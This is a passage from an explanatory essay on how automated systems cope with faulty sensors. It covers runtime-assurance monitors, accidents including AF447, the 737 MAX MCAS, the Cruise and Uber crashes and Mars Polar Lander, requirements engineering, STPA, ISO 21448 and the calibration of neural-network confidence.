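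Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* traces the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Engineers then rewrote the program to filter out such reflections. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers disbelieved warnings of small salvos could have exploited Petrov's rule of thumb by starting with one.

It is less clear how close the world came to war. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post that quotes a press account, says that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff because the system had reported five missiles. If so, Petrov was advising people who already knew of the alarm, and his judgement was not the only barrier to a launch.

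### A simple controller in reserve

Petrov had several minutes to think, but a machine that must respond in a fraction of a second needs a response that its designers have prepared in advance. In run-time assurance, a complex controller does the normal work while a simple, thoroughly tested controller stands by. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could keep the machine safe if it took over now, and switches control before the machine reaches a state where the simple controller no longer could.

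Take a small delivery vehicle that is approaching a wall at 10 m/s. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and takes 0.2 seconds to start. The distance it needs is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 metres.

The monitor therefore lets the complex controller drive until the wall is 12 metres away. Designers can make this controller as complicated as they like, because the vehicle's safety depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the distance measurement.

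If the rangefinder reads 5 metres too far, the monitor switches when the wall is only 7 metres away. The vehicle travels 2 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while braking, then hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The monitor and the simple controller both worked as designed, but braking began too late because the monitor used the same false distance as the complex controller.

One remedy is to add a margin for sensor error. If the rangefinder may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the monitor can switch to the simple controller at a reading of 17 metres, although it will then interrupt the complex controller more often. Another remedy is to give the monitor a different kind of rangefinder. It also helps if the simple controller needs few measurements. Braking in a straight line needs no distance reading, so in this example the bad rangefinder can delay the stop but can't send the vehicle in the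 wrong direction.

### The Cruise robotaxi

A driverless car in traffic can reach a safe state by stopping where it is or by pulling over to the kerb, but it has to choose between them using the same perception system that may have just failed.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* summarises a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car could have stayed where it was, but its software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car then began to pull over, moving forward about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h with the woman underneath.

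Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view, but a wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her. It also got the car's position wrong and did not detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

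The decision rule suggests that the car should have stayed still even without finding her. If dragging a person is 200 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and can't locate her, the chance is far above that threshold. Software can check for a missing pedestrian more easily than it can work out exactly how a collision happened. A car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash, which is a good reason to pull over after a minor knock from another vehicle.

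Cruise also made the accident harder for others to learn from. According to Fortune (2024), the company at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the outside investigations excluded safety engineering recommendations from their scope.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Its airspeed readings came from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes.

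The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one differed too much from the others, they discarded it and averaged the remaining two, and if those two disagreed, they rejected both. This vote could fail if several probes iced up together, so the computers also checked whether the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. At 2:10:05, the sudden drop in the measured speeds made the autopilot disconnect and the computers change to alternate law, the degraded mode without stall protection.

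Up to this point, the machine had handled the fault much as its designers intended. The co-pilot who was flying then pulled the nose up to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

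The displays showed the crew the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but there was no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The autopilot would have come back only if a pilot had pressed a button, but the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back whenever two speeds seemed to agree. For ten seconds it was set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and during the continuous stall warning it was set to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the co-pilot may have followed it.

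A machine that changes mode at a single threshold can switch back and forth when a measurement hovers near that threshold. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that simple cases can be remedied with hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning to a mode than for leaving it. A flight director with such a rule might have stayed off until the speeds had agreed for, say, a minute instead of about one second.

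The iced probes also interfered with the stall warning, although it used separate angle-of-attack vanes. They did so in two ways:

- The angle that triggers the warning depends on Mach number, and is lower at high speed. With all three Mach values falsely low, the threshold rose to about 10°. The BEA believes that this cut short a warning in the first 15 seconds.
- If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angles of attack as invalid and the warning stopped. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings when the airflow was too slow to move the vanes reliably.

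The second rule took effect about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the angle of attack had passed 40° and the measured speeds had fallen. The warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the co-pilot later made the correct move and pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the co-pilot responded by wrongly pulling back, which stopped the warning.

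As in the delivery vehicle, one kind of sensor affected both the normal controller and the monitor. This weakness probably didn't decide the outcome by itself. Neither co-pilot had mentioned the stall warning while it was sounding, and the BEA considers that it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned to the cockpit, at about the time the warning stopped.

The machine might have flown through the whole fault if it had kept control, held the wings level and maintained a known pitch and thrust, which is close to the airline's written procedure for pilots. In a BEA simulation of the first 50 seconds or so without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude changed little. Each displayed speed was wrong for about a minute at most.

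Freezing the last commands would have been riskier. The crew had just selected a lower speed, so the engines were at 84% when level flight needed 95%, and the aircraft would have slowed down. A controller would have needed a table of suitable settings, like the one the pilots had.

### Ford BlueCruise

An alarm sounded when the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected, but a partly automated car can leave its driver to deal with a hazard without any signal. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) examines two such crashes in 2024, which killed three people in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The cars, both Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the BlueCruise system, hit stationary vehicles at night at over 70 mph (about 115 km/h), and neither the cars nor their drivers braked.

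Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The company worried that the sensors would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. This is the base-rate problem from the radar example. A separate emergency braking system could act at any speed, but only when the radar and camera data together gave high confidence.

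In Philadelphia, the combined system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 13 metres away. The detection probably came from the radar, because the camera had registered no threat. The system's confidence in the detection was too low to trigger braking. It requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, which is consistent with the lower confidence threshold for a chime, but this was too late for the driver to react.

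The driver was therefore the only defence, and a camera on the steering column was supposed to check that the driver was watching the road. It gave an alert if the driver looked away for five seconds. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and each glance reset the timer. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated that position, they found another silent failure, in which the system recorded a person looking at a phone as looking through the windscreen.

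The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It recommended that driver monitoring systems add up short glances away and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road. Other causes included the Philadelphia driver's alcohol impairment and speed, which was about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Two crashes can't show how often drivers using BlueCruise step in successfully.

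Even late braking could greatly reduce injuries. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began emergency braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the lower speed reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. From September 2029, a US standard will require automatic braking in most new cars to avoid hitting stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, and to activate at up to about 90 mph.

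### Should a person take over?

The best argument for handing over to a person is that designers can't prepare a response to every fault, and a person may know something they left out. The satellite software had no test for whether a five-missile attack was plausible, but Petrov could judge that for himself. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the flight computers rejected the healthy vane, and the crew and the airline's technicians then worked out that the two vanes that agreed were frozen.

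There is also evidence that pilots usually cope. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar Airbuses. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Accident reports alone are misleading because a successful takeover often results in only a brief incident report or none at all.

The argument against handing over to a person is that the machine tends to do so when the situation is already confusing and the person has had little to do until then. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and better automation makes this worse by giving them fewer failures to practise on. The Air France co-pilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude. The person may also see the same false data as the machine. The 13 successful cases offer limited reassurance, since the BEA found no sign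 that any of the crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In two of those cases, pilots re-engaged an autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

| Case | Time available | Evidence besides the bad sensor | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Minutes | Number of missiles, ground radar | No counterstrike on a false alarm |
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Pitch, thrust and altitude | Little change in altitude at first |
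| Ford BlueCruise | Seconds | The view of the road | A collision |

These outcomes depended on information as well as time. The Air France crew could have done almost nothing for most of a minute and stayed at a safe height, but they needed to know that only the airspeed measurement had failed. The computers had that information and didn't display it. A handover is therefore more likely to work if the machine shows which measurements are in doubt and keeps the vehicle steady while the person works out what is happening. A driver who is looking at a phone two seconds from a stopped car has no time to use an explanation, so the car has to brake by itself.

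## If software does exactly what was specified, is its action right?

The boiler controller with the stuck thermometer has no programming error. It follows its instructions every minute while the room overheats. A mathematician could prove that the program follows its instructions for every possible reading.

### What the proof leaves out

The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a scheme that shows where the problem lies. Zave traces its mature form to their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. It separates three kinds of statement:

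- The requirement, *R*, is what people want to be true of the world. Here, the room should stay close to 20 °C.
- The specification, *S*, is what the machine must do with its inputs and outputs. It must switch the boiler on when the reading is below 20 and off otherwise.
- The environment assumptions, *K*, are what must be true of the world anyway. The reading is within half a degree of the room's temperature, and the room warms up when the boiler is on and cools when it is off.

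The specification is adequate if

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S* together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

If the room cools to 19 °C, *K* implies that the thermometer reads 19.5 or below, *S* requires the controller to switch the boiler on, and *K* implies that the room then warms up. If the thermometer is stuck at 17, this argument fails at its first step. The program still satisfies *S*, but *R* no longer follows. The controller may do the right thing by luck, for example when the room really is cold.

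No specification can avoid this dependence, because *R* is about the temperature and the program has only the reading. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. Programmers therefore don't have to become experts on boilers, but they may not notice when *K* is false.

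Engineers call checking the program against *S* verification. Validation covers the rest of what has to be right.

| Claim | Kind of check | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The program satisfies *S* | Verification | Tests or a mathematical proof |
| *R* follows from *K* and *S* | Validation | A logical argument |
| *K* is true | Validation | Measurements and experience in use |
| *R* is what people need | Validation | Asking the people affected |

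Mathematics can settle the first two claims but not the last two.

### Four accidents

In each of these accidents, the software applied its rule as written.

| | Lufthansa 2904 (1993) | Mars Polar Lander (1999) | Turkish Airlines 1951 (2009) | Lion Air 610 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Allow reverse thrust only with weight on both main landing-gear legs | Below 40 m, stop the engines if any leg has signalled touchdown | Close the throttles just before touchdown | Push the nose down if the angle of attack is too high |
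| Assumption | A landing aircraft soon puts weight on both legs | A leg signals touchdown only when it touches the ground | The left radio altimeter gives the true height | One vane gives the true angle, and pilots quickly correct any mistake |
| What the sensors reported | No weight on the left leg | Touchdown | −8 feet | An angle about 21° too high |
| What was true | The right wheels were on the runway | The legs had just unfolded, about 1,500 m up | The aircraft was at about 2,000 feet | The angle was not excessive |
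| What followed | The aircraft overran the runway and two people died | The lander probably fell the last 40 m | The aircraft stalled and nine people died | The aircraft dived into the sea and 189 people died |

At Warsaw, the leg sensors were right. Reverse thrust and ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift, can both be disastrous in flight, so the Airbus A320 kept them locked until it had evidence of a landing. The spoilers unlocked only when each main leg carried at least 6,300 kg or both sets of main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers unlocked only when both legs carried that load. The crew could not override either lock.

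The official account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished online. The crew expected wind shear, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal, and they banked right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left landing gear did not carry enough weight for the spoilers and reversers to deploy until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the end of the wet 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

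A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft later slowed at about 2 m/s² on average. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped in 87.5²/(2 × 2), or about 1,900 metres, some 100 metres before the end of the runway. The tyres would have gripped less well at first, though, because they carried so little weight. The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, including continuing with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and treated the braking logic as a contributing factor.

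On Mars Polar Lander, the false signal came from a harmless jolt. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the review board report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs the probable sequence:

1. As the legs unfold, the jolt makes a leg's sensor signal touchdown for a few hundredths of a second at most.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it stores a touchdown for that leg.
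3. The signal ends, but the stored touchdown remains.
4. At 40 metres, the software looks for broken sensors by checking whether any of them is signalling touchdown. None is, so they all pass.
5. The software finds a stored touchdown from a sensor that has passed, and it stops the engines. The lander is descending at 13 m/s and hits the ground at about 22 m/s.

A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings. When engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in Mars-like conditions, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds. A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines. Requiring a majority of the legs to agree would have protected better against false signals, but the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown or the lander might tip over.

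The system-level requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. The software specification, which both the programmers and the testers worked from, omitted this requirement, so the program could still pass its tests. For the next lander, engineers added one line of code that cleared the stored touchdown signal.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation rests on ground tests. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence compelling but says the board could not rule out other failures.

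The assumption about the altimeter had already proved false on the Boeing 737-800 used for Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Albright writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the radio altimeter was the airline's most common maintenance complaint on this type of aircraft, and that the same plane's autothrottle had wrongly entered landing mode on two earlier flights. Boeing knew this could happen but considered the cockpit warnings sufficient, in effect relying on the crew instead of the altimeter.

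On 25 February 2009, as the aircraft approached Amsterdam, the left altimeter showed −8 feet and the autothrottle reduced thrust as if for landing, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010). *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) explains that the autopilot meanwhile kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. Either action would have been reasonable in other circumstances, but together they slowed the aircraft towards a stall. The crew added thrust only when the stick shaker went off, just below 500 feet. Air traffic control had also brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the crew ignored signs that they should abandon the approach.

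### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. This also made the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

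The aircraft had two vanes and two flight control computers, but MCAS ran in only one computer on each flight and used only the vane on that side, so the second vane gave it no redundancy. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft powered up.

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali fitted a replacement left vane to a Lion Air MAX. The vane had come from the repair company Xtra Aerospace with a 21° error, according to Bellamy (2019). On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, says the crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem. They switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer, and continued to Jakarta. The captain reported that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, but did not mention the stick shaker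 or the trim switches.

The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds. The captain used the trim switches to move it back, which reset MCAS, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) counts more than 20 further activations over about six minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Holding the nose up eventually took a pull of 103 pounds, while the certification limit for short periods is 75 pounds.

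MCAS moved the stabilizer by about 0.27° a second, up to 2.5° each time. A pilot would have to undo about 0.8° if they responded after three seconds, and the full 2.5° if they took more than nine. Incomplete corrections also add up, so if the pilot undoes only 2° of each 2.5° movement, five activations leave the stabilizer another 2.5° out of position.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. It also assumed that they would trim away the extra force and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The assumption about response time was roughly right, since the captain of flight 610 pulled back on the control column in under two seconds. Pulling the column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active. The captain took ten seconds to use the trim switches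 the first time and eight the second.

Several things made it hard to recognise that the runaway procedure applied. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The false angle reading had also set off the stick shaker and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. The manuals did not describe MCAS, and a software error had disabled a warning light, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

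The assumed pilot response also determined how many sensors MCAS needed. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. More serious ratings require the failure to be rarer. KNKT reports 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours.

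| Rating | Usual limit per flight hour | Would a single vane meet it at that rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, by a factor of about 100 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Only just |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | No, by a factor of about 100 |

KNKT estimates a rate ten times higher for the MAX's own vanes, but bases it on a single failure. It adds that a "hazardous" rating generally means using two sensors. The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses that might have revealed the dependence on one vane. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports KNKT's finding that the single-sensor design met all certification requirements.

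Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty vane, so the test pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting instruments to deal with. KNKT says they faced a movement of only 0.6°, the original limit, and never the 2.5° that Boeing later allowed at low speed. The NTSB, however, notes that pilots re-evaluated the revised MCAS in the simulator and left the rating unchanged. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would undo each movement.

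On 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5°, about 59° more than the right. The crew apparently switched off the electric trim as the procedure required, but the stabilizer was already out of position and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight data suggest they switched the trim back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. Boeing later changed MCAS to act only if both vanes agree, to activate only once for a false reading, and to leave pilots enough control to override it. It went on to develop monitors for the vanes.

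### Are flawed requirements usually to blame?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that broken parts don't explain accidents like these. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* summarise her argument. Software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements, which rest on wrong assumptions about the machine being controlled or leave out some situations. Making the software more reliable doesn't help, because it still follows the flawed requirements.

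Software doesn't wear out the way a vane does, and testing against a specification can't find what the specification omits. Ariane 5 also fits the argument, since its specification required the inertial units to shut down as they did. But these accidents are famous partly because they illustrate the point well, so they can't show what share of all software-related accidents comes from errors in requirements. In Leveson's experiment with John Knight, many failures came from programmers' mistakes rather than the specification. Those failures occurred in a laboratory, though, and ordinary testing probably removes more mistakes of that kind before anyone gets hurt.

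Leveson's remedy is a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that it looks for unsafe interactions even when no component has failed, and that engineers can start it before they have a detailed design. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each command could cause harm. For MCAS's command to push the nose down, the four standard possibilities would be:

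| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The aircraft nears a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The angle is normal but the vane reads 21° too high |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again before the pilot has finished correcting |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer while the pilot pulls back |

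The engineers then look for causes. A common one is that the controller's process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, is wrong. Each cause leads to a new requirement, for example that MCAS must not act when the vanes disagree.

This table is easy to fill in after the accidents, but an analyst might not have thought of every row beforehand. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) considered STPA very effective on real systems but noted that it had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Two analysts could therefore reach different results.

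### Hindsight, maintenance and vague duties

Hindsight is a problem for the whole argument about requirements, because a missing requirement that seems obvious after an accident was previously one of thousands that someone might have written. The JPL board remarks that in hindsight it would have been better not to read Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors above 40 metres. But the engineers had a good reason to read them throughout the descent. Doing so kept the processor load constant, and sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions.

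Even so, people on these projects often knew the relevant fact. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown false signals from the lander's legs, two weeks before the programmers reviewed the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. A full test in 1998 might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and nobody repeated the test after technicians fixed the wiring. Boeing knew about the 737's throttles and had discussed repeated MCAS activations. It is easier to see in hindsight which of many test results mattered, but that doesn't fully excuse the failure to pass them on.

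A second objection is that some of these accidents also required bad hardware and maintenance. Lion Air 610 would probably have landed safely with a good vane. The engineer in Bali reported a satisfactory installation test but had not recorded the values, and the photographs offered as evidence came from another aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB later fitted a vane with a deliberate error of 33°, the same test caught it, so better maintenance might well have saved the flight.

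Better maintenance is less likely to have saved both flights than a requirement to compare the two vanes. The Ethiopian vane failed with a sudden jump instead of a constant error, and MCAS responded in the same way. Vanes will sometimes fail however well airlines maintain them, and comparing their readings protects against more than one kind of fault.

A general requirement such as "respond appropriately to false signals" is too vague to cover every gap in a specification. Mars Polar Lander's software had a similar requirement to ignore false touchdown signals, but it didn't describe those signals, so the designers didn't allow for them and nobody tested for them. A tester needs something more like "a touchdown signal of up to 50 milliseconds while the legs unfold must not stop the engines", and can then feed in such a signal and check whether the engines stop.

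A precise requirement covers only the faults that someone foresaw, while a general duty covers everything but gives a tester nothing to measure. Engineers can keep the general duty as a reminder to look for more hazards, as long as they write a precise requirement for each one they find. An automatic optimiser makes this harder because it may exploit any gap between a requirement's wording and what the engineers intended.

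### Harm without a malfunction

At Warsaw no part of the aircraft was faulty, and Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors behaved as they normally did when the legs unfolded. The car industry has a standard for harm of this kind, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It deals with what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, and applies when a car works as its designers intended but that isn't good enough for the situation. Malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics are covered by a separate standard, ISO 26262.

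The shortcoming may be in the specification, which might not cover what the car should do when a pedestrian is underneath it. It may also be a limit on performance, such as a camera that can't detect a cyclist against a low sun. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for circumstances that expose either kind of shortcoming. It also requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

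ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm with tests | No harm, but no evidence of safety either |
| Hazardous | Improve the design or restrict where the car uses the function | Search with varied tests, and keep monitoring cars on the road |

The aim is to make the risk from both hazardous groups acceptably small. Ford's BlueCruise had a known hazard, because Ford deliberately designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at high speeds. Under this approach, the developers have to show that the software follows that rule and also judge how often a car will meet a stopped vehicle while its driver is looking away. If the risk is too high, they could lower the maximum speed, improve the sensors or monitor the driver more strictly.

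The standard leaves developers to justify which risks are acceptable, and testing cannot prove that they have found every unknown hazard. The Cruise robotaxi may have encountered such a hazard. Other developers can now test how their own cars respond to a person trapped underneath.

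## Do learned perception systems notice a missing or misleading sensor?

A camera pointed at a low sun still delivers complete pictures, and nothing marks them as invalid. Developers can't write a rule for finding a cyclist in a picture, because nobody knows how to describe a cyclist in terms of pixels, so they train a neural network. This is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match labelled examples. Neural networks work far better than hand-written rules did, but they add the environment assumption that sensor data on the road will resemble the training data. Nobody can state this assumption precisely, and it is false when a camera is dazzled or a lidar fails. The network usually still produces an output in those cases.

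### Where the sensors come together

Many self-driving cars carry cameras for colour and detail, lidar for accurate distances, and radar for distance and speed. Designers can combine the data at three stages, and combining it at any of them can hide a disagreement between sensors.

| Stage | What the software combines | How a disagreement can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Lidar points and the pixels that line up with them | The software pairs a point with the wrong pixels and then treats them as one measurement |
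| Features | Lists of numbers that a network computes from each sensor's data | The numbers blend, and a conflict looks like mild doubt |
| Detections | A finished list of objects from each sensor | A rule drops an object that only one sensor reported |

Combining raw data keeps the most information but depends on exact alignment. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, a lidar point 50 metres away lines up with a spot about 0.9 metres to one side. The system may then give a pedestrian's lidar points the colour of the wall behind.

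Suppose a network combines lidar and camera features by averaging two numbers between 0 and 1, each representing one sensor's evidence for an obstacle. If the lidar value is 0.9 and the camera value is 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as when both are 0.5. Later layers receive only the average, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Real networks combine hundreds of features and may preserve some trace of the conflict, but ordinary training does little to encourage this if the sensors nearly always agree in the training data.

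Lists of detections are the easiest for an engineer to inspect, but they leave out weak evidence. Suppose each sensor reports only objects with a probability above 50%, and that an obstacle is present in 1% of places. If the camera data and the radar data each raise the probability of an obstacle to 45% on their own, neither list includes it. But if the two sensors' errors are independent, combining the data with Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 98.5%.

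### The Uber crash in Tempe

Software can also lose a correct detection after the sensors have made it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

The NTSB's full 2019 accident report found that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and switched labels several times. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

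Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it assumed her motion from the label. It treated an "other" object as stationary and often predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its own lane. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved more than 5 metres sideways in four seconds, and a continuous track would have shown that movement regardless of the label.

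Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber had worried about false alarms, the software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, had a chance to act. When that second ended, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian, and the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

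The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and was about 23 metres from the pedestrian when the one-second suppression began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 10 m/s instead of 17. An earlier correct prediction would have helped much more. Uber later removed the suppression and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

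### Why a network can be confident about bad data

The labels in Tempe at least changed, which a monitor could have treated as a warning. A network can also give a single wrong answer with high confidence. A typical classifier calculates a score *z* for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The network's probabilities always add up to 1 over the labels that its designers provided, and there is usually no label for "the camera is dazzled". With scores of 4 for "clear road" and 0 for "obstacle", the network gives "clear road" a probability of 98.2%. If a fault makes the pixel values unusually large and both scores double, to 8 and 0, that probability rises to 99.97%, although the picture contains no better evidence about the road.

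Developers can calibrate the probabilities, or make them more realistic, by dividing all the scores by a constant. They choose the constant so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. In *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a constant of 1.45, which would lower the 98.2% above to about 94%. They note that earlier experiments found calibration on clean data may not last once the inputs change.

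Their own experiment shows how much a missing sensor can matter. Warehouse workers wore three motion sensors, one on the left, one on the right and one on the trunk, and a model classified each two-second stretch of data as one of seven activities, such as walking or pushing a cart. The researchers trained the model on four workers, tuned it on two others and tested it on two more. They measured its performance by macro-F1, which gives each activity a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by false alarms and missed detections, then averages the scores with equal weight so that common activities don't dominate.

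| Fault | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.696 |
| Right sensor delayed by 0.1 seconds | 0.665 |
| A fifth of the trunk sensor's data lost | 0.586 |
| Noise, 10% of the signal's normal spread | 0.564 |
| Noise, 25% of the signal's normal spread | 0.506 |
| Left sensor missing | 0.492 |
| Right sensor missing | 0.435 |
| Trunk sensor missing | 0.365 |

Guo and colleagues then added a gate that could accept the model's answer, request fresh data from one sensor, or pass the decision to a higher-level controller. Across the seven faults, 33.0% of answers were wrong when the system accepted all of them. With the gate, 13.8% of accepted answers were wrong, but the gate accepted only about a third of cases and passed 57% to the controller.

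The gate didn't have to detect the faults, because the researchers gave it a quality score for each sensor, from 1 for a clean one to 0 for a missing one. A simpler gate that used only the model's confidence cut the error rate to 14.7%, compared with 26.6% for one that used only the quality scores. Confidence was therefore quite a good guide here, though both gates had been tuned on the same kinds of fault that appeared in the test. Unfamiliar faults would be a harder test of whether confidence is reliable.

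### Training with sensors missing

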